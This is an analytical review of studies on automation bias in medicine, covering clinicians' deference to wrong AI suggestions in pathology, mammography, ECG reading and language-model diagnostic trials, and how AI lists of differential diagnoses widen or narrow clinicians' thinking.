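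A weight above 1 can be good reasoning. Suppose a doctor and an AI both start from even odds that a patient has a clot and examine entirely separate evidence, and the doctor arrives at 70% and the AI at 80%. By Bayes's theorem, their odds multiply to 7/3 × 4, or about 9.3 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. A doctor who correctly moves from 70% to 90% therefore has a weight of 2. In practice, the two share much of their evidence, so the correct answer will be lower than 90%.

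The weight a doctor gives the advice also doesn't show, by itself, whether the doctor is anchoring. If doctor and adviser are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, it makes sense to average their estimates equally, so 0.5 is a reasonable target. The weight should be higher if the adviser is much more accurate than the doctor, and lower if it is less accurate.

### Pathologists and an AI that counts tumour cells

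In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both switches and weights in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

Each expert estimated 20 images unaided. After a two-week gap, meant to let them forget their answers, they estimated the same images with the AI's estimate shown. They also saw the cells it had detected and example images as an explanation. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others.

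| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error after a harmful switch (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Rosbach and colleagues counted switches using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 38 were harmful, changing a correct estimate to an incorrect one, and 29 were helpful. The rate of harmful switches was therefore 38/560, or about 7%.

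Harmful switches therefore outnumbered helpful ones, even though the AI reduced the experts' average error. This is possible because a switch records only whether an estimate crossed the threshold, not how far it moved. An expert who moves from 70% to 45% when the truth is 40% has improved greatly without crossing the threshold, while one who moves from 24% to 26% when the truth is 20% has made a harmful switch. The average error is more informative for most purposes, but a laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample is good enough to sequence should look at the switches.

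The weights come from a regression that predicts the expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. Across all the images, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as moderate anchoring. For comparison, they cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors using a cancer-risk algorithm had an average weight of advice of 0.54.

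The average weight of 0.44 that the experts gave the AI seems about right. The AI's figure was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234, and advice about as accurate as one's own judgement should get roughly half the weight. The experts also gave the AI more weight when it was closer to the truth (0.74) than when it was further away (0.30), though 0.30 is still considerable for advice that makes an estimate worse.

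All these weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without it. An expert who ignored the AI and simply looked at the image again would give a somewhat different second estimate. If that estimate happened to be closer to the truth, it would usually also be closer to any AI estimate near the truth, and the regression would attribute the change to the AI. Some experts near the 25% line would also cross it by chance, in either direction. A comparison group that made two unaided estimates would have shown how much to subtract from the 0.44 and the 7%.

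Time pressure increased the experts' reliance on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a modified weight of advice, which divides how far the expert moved by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. The score always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores direction, so a doctor who starts at 30%, sees the AI's figure of 50% and drops to 10% scores 0.33, as if partly persuaded. The average score showed a statistically significant rise, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Harmful switches were no more frequent under the countdown. The errors that followed them were larger, but with only 19 in each condition and a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance.

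More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The modified weight fell by 0.06 with each step up the four experience bands, so experts with more than 15 years in practice would score about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. But only two participants were in the lowest band, and Liaw and colleagues found no significant effect of training level on anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues point out that relying less on the AI can also mean ignoring good advice.

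Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also moved slightly less toward the AI's figure, by 0.03 for each point of confidence on a five-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. Those who were more confident in their AI-aided estimates relied on the AI more, by 0.08 per point. The researchers suggest that experts who feel reassured by the AI follow it more, but the reverse is just as plausible: experts who have moved close to the AI's figure may feel surer because the two now agree.

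### The older figure of 6% to 11%

Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reported in a 2012 systematic review of automation bias. In a doctoral thesis that covers the same review, Goddard describes the four studies behind that range:

- Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested two early diagnostic programs. The correct diagnosis appeared only after the consultation in 12% of cases and disappeared after it in 6%.
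- Berner and colleagues (2003), who also tested a diagnostic program, found harmful switches in 21 of 272 cases, or 8%.
- Westbrook and colleagues (2005) let clinicians search for information online. Their correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, while 7% of answers changed from right to wrong.
- McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) let family doctors and other primary care physicians choose their own electronic sources, and 11% of answers changed from right to wrong.

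Rosbach and colleagues take the match as a sign that automation bias is much the same across clinical settings. The match is weak evidence for that, because two of the four older studies did not involve software that suggests a diagnosis, and the share of all cases with a harmful switch depends heavily on how often clinicians have the opportunity to make one. In the 100 cases, the clinician was right and the AI wrong 9 times, and the clinician gave in a third of the time, for a rate of 3%. With a worse AI that created 21 such opportunities, the same susceptibility would produce a rate of 7%. Goddard observes that the studies in the review rarely stated how accurate the software was, so nobody can adjust their rates for this difference. A buyer who hears that an AI causes harmful switches in 7% of cases also needs to know how many cases gave clinicians the chance to make one.

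### Why the unaided answer matters

The AI is wrong in 15 of the 100 cases, and the clinician ends up with its wrong diagnosis in 9 of those. From the final answers alone, a researcher would conclude that the clinician follows 60% of the AI's bad advice, but in 6 of the 9 cases the clinician had already made the same mistake unaided. For this reason, Goddard calls harmful switches the clearest measure of automation bias. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the broader definition, which would count all 9 cases as over-reliance.

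A control group can partly substitute for a clinician's first answer. Goddard pooled four experiments, three on reading heart tracings and one on checking drug orders, that compared clinicians who received wrong computer output with others who worked without it. Those who received the wrong output made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 times out of 407 (42%) for those without it. The wrong output increased the risk of a wrong decision by an estimated 26% (plausible range 11% to 44%). Most of the wrong decisions among clinicians who received it would probably have happened without it.

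Such a comparison is especially useful for an AI-first workflow, where there is no unaided answer to record. It can also be used in trials with seeded errors, which present deliberately wrong AI suggestions. However, it shows only the average effect, not which clinicians changed their minds. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this limitation by collecting the unaided answers two weeks earlier, but this introduced random variation between the two occasions.

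Recording a clinician's diagnosis before showing the AI's still misses one kind of influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. In the six cases where both are wrong, the clinician's diagnosis does not change, so measuring switches detects no influence. But a doctor who tentatively diagnoses a heart attack, then sees the AI agree, may cancel the scan that would have shown a torn artery. To detect that, researchers would have to compare which tests doctors order and how confident they are with and without the AI.

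## What wrong suggestions cost, and what is lost when right ones are ignored

Researchers can estimate the harm from wrong suggestions most directly by deliberately planting them in some cases and comparing clinicians who saw them with clinicians who did not. The loss from ignoring correct suggestions is harder to observe, so researchers usually infer it by comparing clinicians who can consult a model with the same model working alone.

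### Wrong advice to physicians with AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial later published in NEJM AI, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six vignettes to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each vignette came with recommendations from GPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

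| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points and leading-diagnosis accuracy by about 37 points on the cases that contained it. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the reductions among those who consulted it were about 40 and 52 points, respectively. Scores also varied more in the group whose advice contained errors, as one would expect if some physicians caught them and others did not.

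The trial had no group that worked without AI. Part of the 14 points therefore reflects help that only the other group received, so the trial cannot show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that this result shows the effect of wrong information, and that a human colleague's error would have the same effect. Staal and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment gives the objection some support, since residents did far worse with a wrong diagnosis than with a right one when both were presented as a colleague's. Automation bias is meant to be specific to machines, but both of Qazi and colleagues' groups received their advice from an AI, so the trial cannot show whether doctors trusted the computer too much or would have believed the same advice from anyone.

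To help decide between the two readings, researchers could give another group of doctors identical wrong recommendations under the name of an experienced colleague. In an invented example, doctors score 70% on these cases unaided and 50% after the colleague's wrong advice. If they also score 50% after the AI's wrong advice, the source makes no difference and the objection holds. If they score 35%, the extra 15-point drop comes from believing that the advice was a machine's.

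The trial would also need to present the correct recommendations under both names, the AI's and a colleague's. If doctors follow the AI more readily both when it is right and when it is wrong, they may think it is more accurate than a colleague, perhaps with good reason. A record of which parts of the case they read would show whether they also checked less.

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second can overturn the first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the first opinion came from an AI or a human, and whether the second reader knew which. The odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came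 from the AI rather than a human.

These radiologists evidently did not defer to the AI more than to a colleague. But the AI and the human first readers made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. To rule that out, a study would have to give radiologists identical advice, labeled as coming from an AI in some cases and from a colleague in others.

Other evidence also suggests that an AI label can reduce trust. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* summarises a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students gave feedback attributed to ChatGPT less weight than people usually give to advice.

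If the objection is right, the 14 points matter just as much to patients, but a hospital would do better to teach staff to check any second opinion, including a colleague's, than to warn them about computers.

### Computer readings of heart tracings

Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, produced automatic interpretations long before language models existed. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) asked internal medicine residents to read tracings with and without the computer's interpretation. Overall, seeing it raised the share of findings that residents read correctly from about 49% to 55%. When the computer was wrong, residents agreed with its error about two thirds of the time if they saw its interpretation and about one third of the time if they didn't. So residents would have made roughly half of the errors that looked like deference to the computer anyway.

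A wrong computer reading can also change the treatment doctors recommend without changing their diagnosis. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) was a randomised trial that used a single ECG tracing. The computer's error had no effect on how residents interpreted the tracing, but 30% of those who saw the error recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among residents who had themselves concluded that the heart was short of blood, 54% of those who saw the error recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. Seeing the same conclusion in the computer's reading may have made them confident enough to recommend it.

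*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study, found a similar split in breast imaging. When residents graded a case correctly despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. They did the reverse, choosing the right management after a wrong grade, in only 4.3% of evaluations. A test that records only the diagnosis will miss the harm from these management changes.

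*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) examined 988 Swedish primary care patients whose ECGs had been labelled by software as showing one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The label was wrong for 89 of them (9%). Doctors corrected about 60% of these errors but let 36 stand, and 12 patients, about one in 80 of those examined, received blood-thinning drugs they did not need. The study cannot show how many of those doctors would have made the same mistake without the software.

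### Mammograms with a wrong category or a missing mark

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported some of the largest drops in accuracy. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

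| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that more experienced radiologists did better, though the very experienced group had only five members. Nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap of up to 60 points combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the system was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how a working product performs.

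*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They interpreted 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI's marks on the images.

 

The AI marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. In the 14 cases where it missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. In another 14 cases, the AI marked healthy tissue as suspicious, but the share of healthy cases the readers correctly cleared rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. Missing marks therefore did more harm than false ones. However, both changes would also appear if the readers had become more reluctant to recall patients in the second round, so the AI may not explain all of the fall. Hall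 (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

### Models with a built-in bias

An AI can also be wrong in the same way for a whole group of patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how such errors affect the judgments of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They assessed two vignettes without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or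 over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced each prediction.

| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm, even though they sometimes highlighted something plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density. Without heatmaps, the loss from the biased model was almost four times the gain from the standard one. If those effects stayed constant, a hospital would benefit overall only if the model worked normally for more than about 80% of its patients (the loss, 11.3, divided by the loss and gain combined, 14.2).

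A 2026 simulation led by Filippo Pesapane found more benefit from heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists followed wrong AI advice in about 36% of cases when it appeared before their own reading, and in about 18% when heatmaps accompanied it. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

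### Medical students in 2026

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 111 medical students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The students, who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations, answered 25 multiple-choice questions. They got 21% right without an explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Teng and colleagues conclude that AI falsehoods harm novices more than correct guidance helps them.

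The misleading explanations clearly did harm, but it is puzzling that the correct ones did not help. If the questions had five options, guessing would score 20%, so the students with no explanation did hardly better than chance. Solan (2026), in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports that 70% of the wrong answers in the misleading group were the option that the explanation promoted. That is about 64% of all the group's answers. It is hard to see why students would follow a wrong explanation 64% of the time but answer correctly only 23% of the time after a correct one of similar length and format. Perhaps the correct explanations did not point clearly to an answer.

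Both kinds of explanation raised the students' confidence, from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to tell which answers were wrong.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found a net benefit in a more natural exercise. After a lecture on AI's limitations, 185 second-year students ranked their diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the weakest students gained most. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed its influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped. The study had no comparison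 group, and some students might have changed their rankings on a second look anyway.

Clinical experience may offer some protection. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which a model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady despite bad advice. But the physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues and the senior radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues did lose accuracy, so a buyer should not rely on experience as a safeguard.

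Supervision might help as well. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast Teng and colleagues' result with a 12-month study of 372 senior students who used AI under experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported better AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Those scores came from the students' own survey answers, not a test of their diagnoses.

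### When good advice makes little difference

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 8 points better with access. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without access, so physicians with access achieved about an eighth of that possible gain, and probably no more than half.

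The researchers recovered transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians with access to the model, and all 22 had used it. Some may have read a correct suggestion and kept their own diagnosis, which would be the opposite of automation bias. The trial cannot confirm this because the physicians did not record an answer before consulting the model.

Other physicians may never have seen the model's best answer. When the model worked alone, the researchers gave it the whole case and a prompt they had refined over several attempts, whereas the physicians wrote their own questions. Goh and colleagues suggest training clinicians to write better prompts or building ready-made ones into the software. If poor prompts are the problem, urging physicians to trust the AI more would achieve little.

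The scoring may also have favoured the model. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each, and then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. The findings were worth up to 12 points and the final diagnosis only 2. A language model can fill in such a grid in detail within seconds, while a physician with an hour for up to six cases has to be brief. Some of the model's 16-point lead may therefore reflect more complete written answers rather than better diagnosis.

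As models improve, more is lost when physicians ignore their advice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists newer comparisons in which models outperformed physicians, including on complex cases.

### Larger gains in later trials

Later trials show that clinicians can benefit far more than Goh and colleagues' physicians did. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, run from December 2024 to May 2025 with a similar scoring method. Physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians with access to it, so they achieved about 70% of the improvement that matching its score would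 have brought.

Both groups had received the training, so the trial cannot show what it contributed. The physicians had more room to improve than those in Goh and colleagues' trial, since the group without the model scored 42.6%, compared with 74% in that trial.

Qazi and colleagues' physicians scored 73.3% even with errors in half of the recommendations, compared with 42.6% for the unaided physicians in the other trial. Both trials recruited AI-trained physicians in Pakistan and allowed 75 minutes for up to six cases, so advice that was wrong half the time may still have been better than none. However, the physicians and perhaps the cases differed, and only an unaided group in the same trial could show whether the advice helped.

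Clinicians can sometimes improve on the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its errors while accepting enough of its good advice.

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025) allows a rough comparison of the two failures in the same readers. Inexperienced residents diagnosed 87.5% of patients correctly before seeing the AI's result. After seeing it, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%. The resident's original mistake remained in 8.4% of patients, more than five times the share in which a right diagnosis was abandoned. The AI was presumably wrong about some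 of those patients, so 8.4% is an upper limit on how often the residents ignored good advice.

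## When an AI's list of diagnoses widens or narrows a clinician's thinking

Most diagnostic software offers a list of possible diagnoses rather than a single answer. The usual argument for a list is that it can include diseases the clinician had not thought of. But a clinician who finds a favoured diagnosis on the list may take that as confirmation and stop considering others. Researchers have found some evidence of both effects, and their results depend partly on which outcomes they measure.

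### Three meanings of "wider"

Take again the man with the torn aorta. His doctor has written down only "heart attack" when a program lists heart attack, aortic dissection, a clot in the lung and inflammation around the heart. The doctor's thinking could then become wider in three senses:

- The doctor writes down more diagnoses.
- The doctor's list now includes the right one, dissection.
- The doctor investigates more of the alternatives, by asking whether the pain moved to the back, measuring blood pressure in both arms or ordering a scan.

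Listing aortic dissection helps the patient only if the doctor investigates it. One doctor can copy down all four diagnoses and still treat him for a heart attack, while another adds only dissection, orders the scan and saves him. A doctor who adds three unlikely diseases and tests for each, however, delays treatment and risks false alarms.

Researchers mostly measure the first two senses, because a written list is easy to collect and score. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 systematic review, compares programs by where they ranked the correct diagnosis, how complete their lists were, and what users then wrote on their own lists. Many experiments cannot measure investigation, because their vignettes give the clinician every finding at once.

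### Fuller lists, more often with the right diagnosis

The best evidence that software widens a differential comes from studies in which clinicians diagnosed cases first unaided and then with its help. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested Iliad and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), two programs that matched a patient's findings against several hundred coded diseases. The 216 participants were faculty physicians, residents and final-year students at three American medical centres, and each worked on nine hard cases.

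Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues tested Isabel, a web system for children's medicine, in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006). A user typed in a short summary of the findings and got ten suggested diagnoses, not ranked by likelihood. Seventy-six British paediatricians and medical students made 751 attempts at 24 written cases.

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model trained further on medical material. Twenty American internists worked through 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

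| | Friedman and colleagues: Iliad, QMR | Ramnarayan and colleagues: Isabel | McDuff and colleagues: AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses per list, before and after | limited to 6 | 3.9, then 5.7 | 6.4, then 7.6 |
| Lists with the right diagnosis, before and after | 39.5%, then 45.4% | 67.5%, then 74.7% | about 31%, then 52% |
| Right diagnosis gained | 12.0% | 7.2% | 24% |
| Right diagnosis lost | 6.0% | 0% | 4% |

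For Isabel, "right" means the diagnosis that an expert panel thought most likely.

With Iliad and QMR, the limit of six diagnoses may explain some of the losses, since a new suggestion could push the right diagnosis off a full list. Students gained significantly more than the doctors did. Without the students, the improvement was from 46.4% to 50.8%, according to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*. There was no comparison group, so some of the changes may have come just from looking at the case again.

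Ramnarayan and colleagues guarded against that by hiding the case once the participant had asked for suggestions. In 94 of the 751 attempts (12.5%), participants then added at least one important diagnosis, meaning one the panel considered unsafe to leave out. Isabel had listed every important diagnosis they added.

Most of what they added was less useful. The average list grew by 1.8 diagnoses, of which 0.7 were irrelevant. Participants added 130 important diagnoses, about 0.17 per attempt, or about a tenth of all the diagnoses they added. Students' lists grew by 2.6 diagnoses, including 1.1 irrelevant ones, while consultants' grew by 1.3, including 0.3 irrelevant ones. Even with Isabel's help, participants left out something important in an average of 5.0 of their 12 cases, down from 5.5. One participant who had omitted meningitis saw it among the suggestions and did not add it. The paper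 lists Isabel's maker among its authors' affiliations, and the doctors in the study were registered users of the system, though few used it regularly.

McDuff and colleagues did have a comparison group. For each case, one internist used AMIE and another used search engines and reference works. The internists who searched listed 6.9 diagnoses on average, and their lists included the right one in 44% of cases, compared with 52% with AMIE. But they put the right diagnosis first almost as often as the internists using AMIE (24.3% and 25.2% of cases). AMIE's advantage therefore came almost entirely from correct diagnoses ranked below first place. Specialists who had read the full case, including its outcome, also judged more of the AMIE-assisted lists to contain every reasonable candidate.

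Interviews afterwards showed that the internists had tended to keep to the list they wrote first. McDuff and colleagues suggest that having to write one may have strengthened this tendency. They did not measure it, but the scores limit how strong it can have been. AMIE alone included the right diagnosis on 59% of its lists. The internists went from 31% on their first lists to 52% on their final ones, closing almost three quarters of the gap. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial closed about an eighth of the gap, though on a different kind of score. One difference is that the AMIE screen already contained the case and a suggested question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses, so the internists did not have to devise a prompt. Google built AMIE on PaLM 2, which is several generations old, and a newer model would probably help more.

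### Whether clinicians investigate more

The internists in the AMIE study were given the whole case and could not request more information, but Ramnarayan and colleagues recorded which tests participants would order. After seeing Isabel's suggestions, participants added at least one important test in 70 attempts (9.3%), 86 tests in total. They also removed 64 important tests that they had planned to order. The net gain was only 22 important tests, or one for every 34 attempts, although participants added 130 important diagnoses and removed none. Ramnarayan and colleagues point out that Isabel suggested diseases without directly stating which tests to order for each.

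Doctors' notes indirectly show what they asked. In *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* (2021), Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney analysed the notes of 34 British family doctors who each saw 12 actors playing patients. The doctors saw six with their usual record system and then, on another day, six with the early-suggestion tool that Kostopoulou's team had built. They recorded an average of 12.2 pieces of information per patient without the tool and 15.7 with it. The average number of pieces unrelated to the doctor's final diagnosis rose from 3.8 to 6.1.

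We would expect that if the doctors were exploring more possibilities. But the tool also made recording easier, with menus of symptoms for each suggested disease, so the doctors may have been writing down answers to questions they would have asked anyway. Their diagnoses were more accurate, although the number of investigations they ordered did not rise significantly. They may have used the extra questions to choose better tests.

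More recent software can suggest questions as well as diseases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, a system based on GPT-4o listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses, with questions to ask and examinations to carry out. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others. Assisted consultations lasted 10.7% longer. The main outcomes do not include a count of questions, so the extra time might mean that the physicians asked more, or only that they were reading the screen.

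In the same trial, the AI's suggestions may have narrowed physicians' thinking. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. One of the three authors is affiliated with the system's maker.

Evidence from real patients is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers compared doctors' notes for these patients with notes for patients who had not used it, and found no detectable difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, but the result also doesn't show that doctors considered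 more diagnoses.

### When the clinician's own diagnosis is on the list

Kourtidis and colleagues expected a list of possible diagnoses to make family physicians less certain and more willing to change their minds. In their first experiment, 194 physicians read the opening of a case of chest pain and one of breathlessness, and gave a diagnosis for each. For one of the two cases, they then saw an alphabetical list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses for at least ten seconds. After reading more findings, which were ambiguous, they changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with a list and 47% of cases without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some physicians complained that the list was long, distracting and confusing.

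The researchers then cut the list to 12 diagnoses and wrote new cases of chest pain and constipation. This time 248 physicians could request up to seven more findings, all meant to be neutral, and rate how far each one supported their diagnosis. Physicians who saw the list rated the findings as more supportive than those who didn't, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Most of the physicians who saw the list had found their own diagnosis on it. To test whether this had reassured them, the researchers showed new physicians the same list with the most likely diagnosis removed.

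The table covers only the physicians who had begun with that most likely diagnosis.

| | No list | List with their diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings requested, out of 7 | 4.12 | 4.38 | 4.42 |
| Perceived support from the findings (0 to 10) | 5.50 | 5.90 | 5.57 |
| Rise in certainty (scale of 0 to 10) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Changed their diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
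| Alternatives listed at the end | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

Physicians who saw their own diagnosis on the list found the most support for it, gained the most certainty and changed their minds least. This looks like narrowing, but only two differences were statistically significant. Physicians changed their diagnosis about half as often when it was on the list as when it was missing (9.4% versus 18.9%). Across all 248 physicians, they also saw more support for their diagnosis in the findings with a list than without one.

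The experiments give no real evidence that a list makes physicians request less information. According to the paper's abstract, physicians who saw their own diagnosis on the list tended to request less, but the difference was negligible (4.38 findings against 4.42), and physicians with no list requested the fewest.

It is also unclear whether the list made physicians less likely to change their diagnosis. Across all 248 physicians, 15% changed it with a list and 19% without, which was not a significant difference. The table shows a wider gap, 9.4% against 18.0%, but Kourtidis and colleagues do not report a test of it. The list always came with the second of the two cases, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The physicians who saw the shortened list were a separate sample, not randomly assigned, and they were asked to "also consider" the diagnoses on it.

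The experiments also cannot show that keeping a diagnosis was a mistake. The extra findings were neutral by design, so a physician who still thinks a patient has strained a chest muscle after seven of them may be right.

Finding a diagnosis on an AI's list should reassure a doctor only slightly if the program lists it almost as often for patients who don't have it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program lists muscular pain for 95% of the chest-pain patients who have it and, because it is so common, for 80% of those who don't. If a doctor already thinks the probability of muscular pain is 60%, seeing it on the list should raise that to about 64%.

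- If muscular pain is on the list, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The odds rise to 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%.
- If it is missing, the ratio is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The odds fall to 0.375 to 1, a probability of 27%.

If an AI's list is long, the appearance of a common diagnosis is very weak evidence that the patient has it, but its absence should raise serious doubt. A designer could tell clinicians this, or show them how often a diagnosis appears on the list when the patient doesn't have it.

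### Lists of the same length with less of the doctor in them

A clinician's list can also change without becoming longer or shorter. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses by Physicians*, gave 22 Japanese physicians 16 written cases. The physicians had two minutes per case and could enter up to three diagnoses. Half of them saw an AI's list of ten suggested diagnoses. Both groups filled about 92% of the available spaces, but 70% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the AI's list were also on it, compared with 55% from those who did not.

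The difference was 10 points for the physicians' leading diagnoses and 19 points for their third choices. Physicians seem to have mostly kept their own first idea and borrowed their alternatives from the AI. That may be harmless if the AI's alternatives are better than theirs. But in eight of the 16 cases, the AI's ten diagnoses did not include the right one, and 56% of the physicians' diagnoses still matched something on the list.

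The main report of the same trial, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, shows what happened to accuracy.

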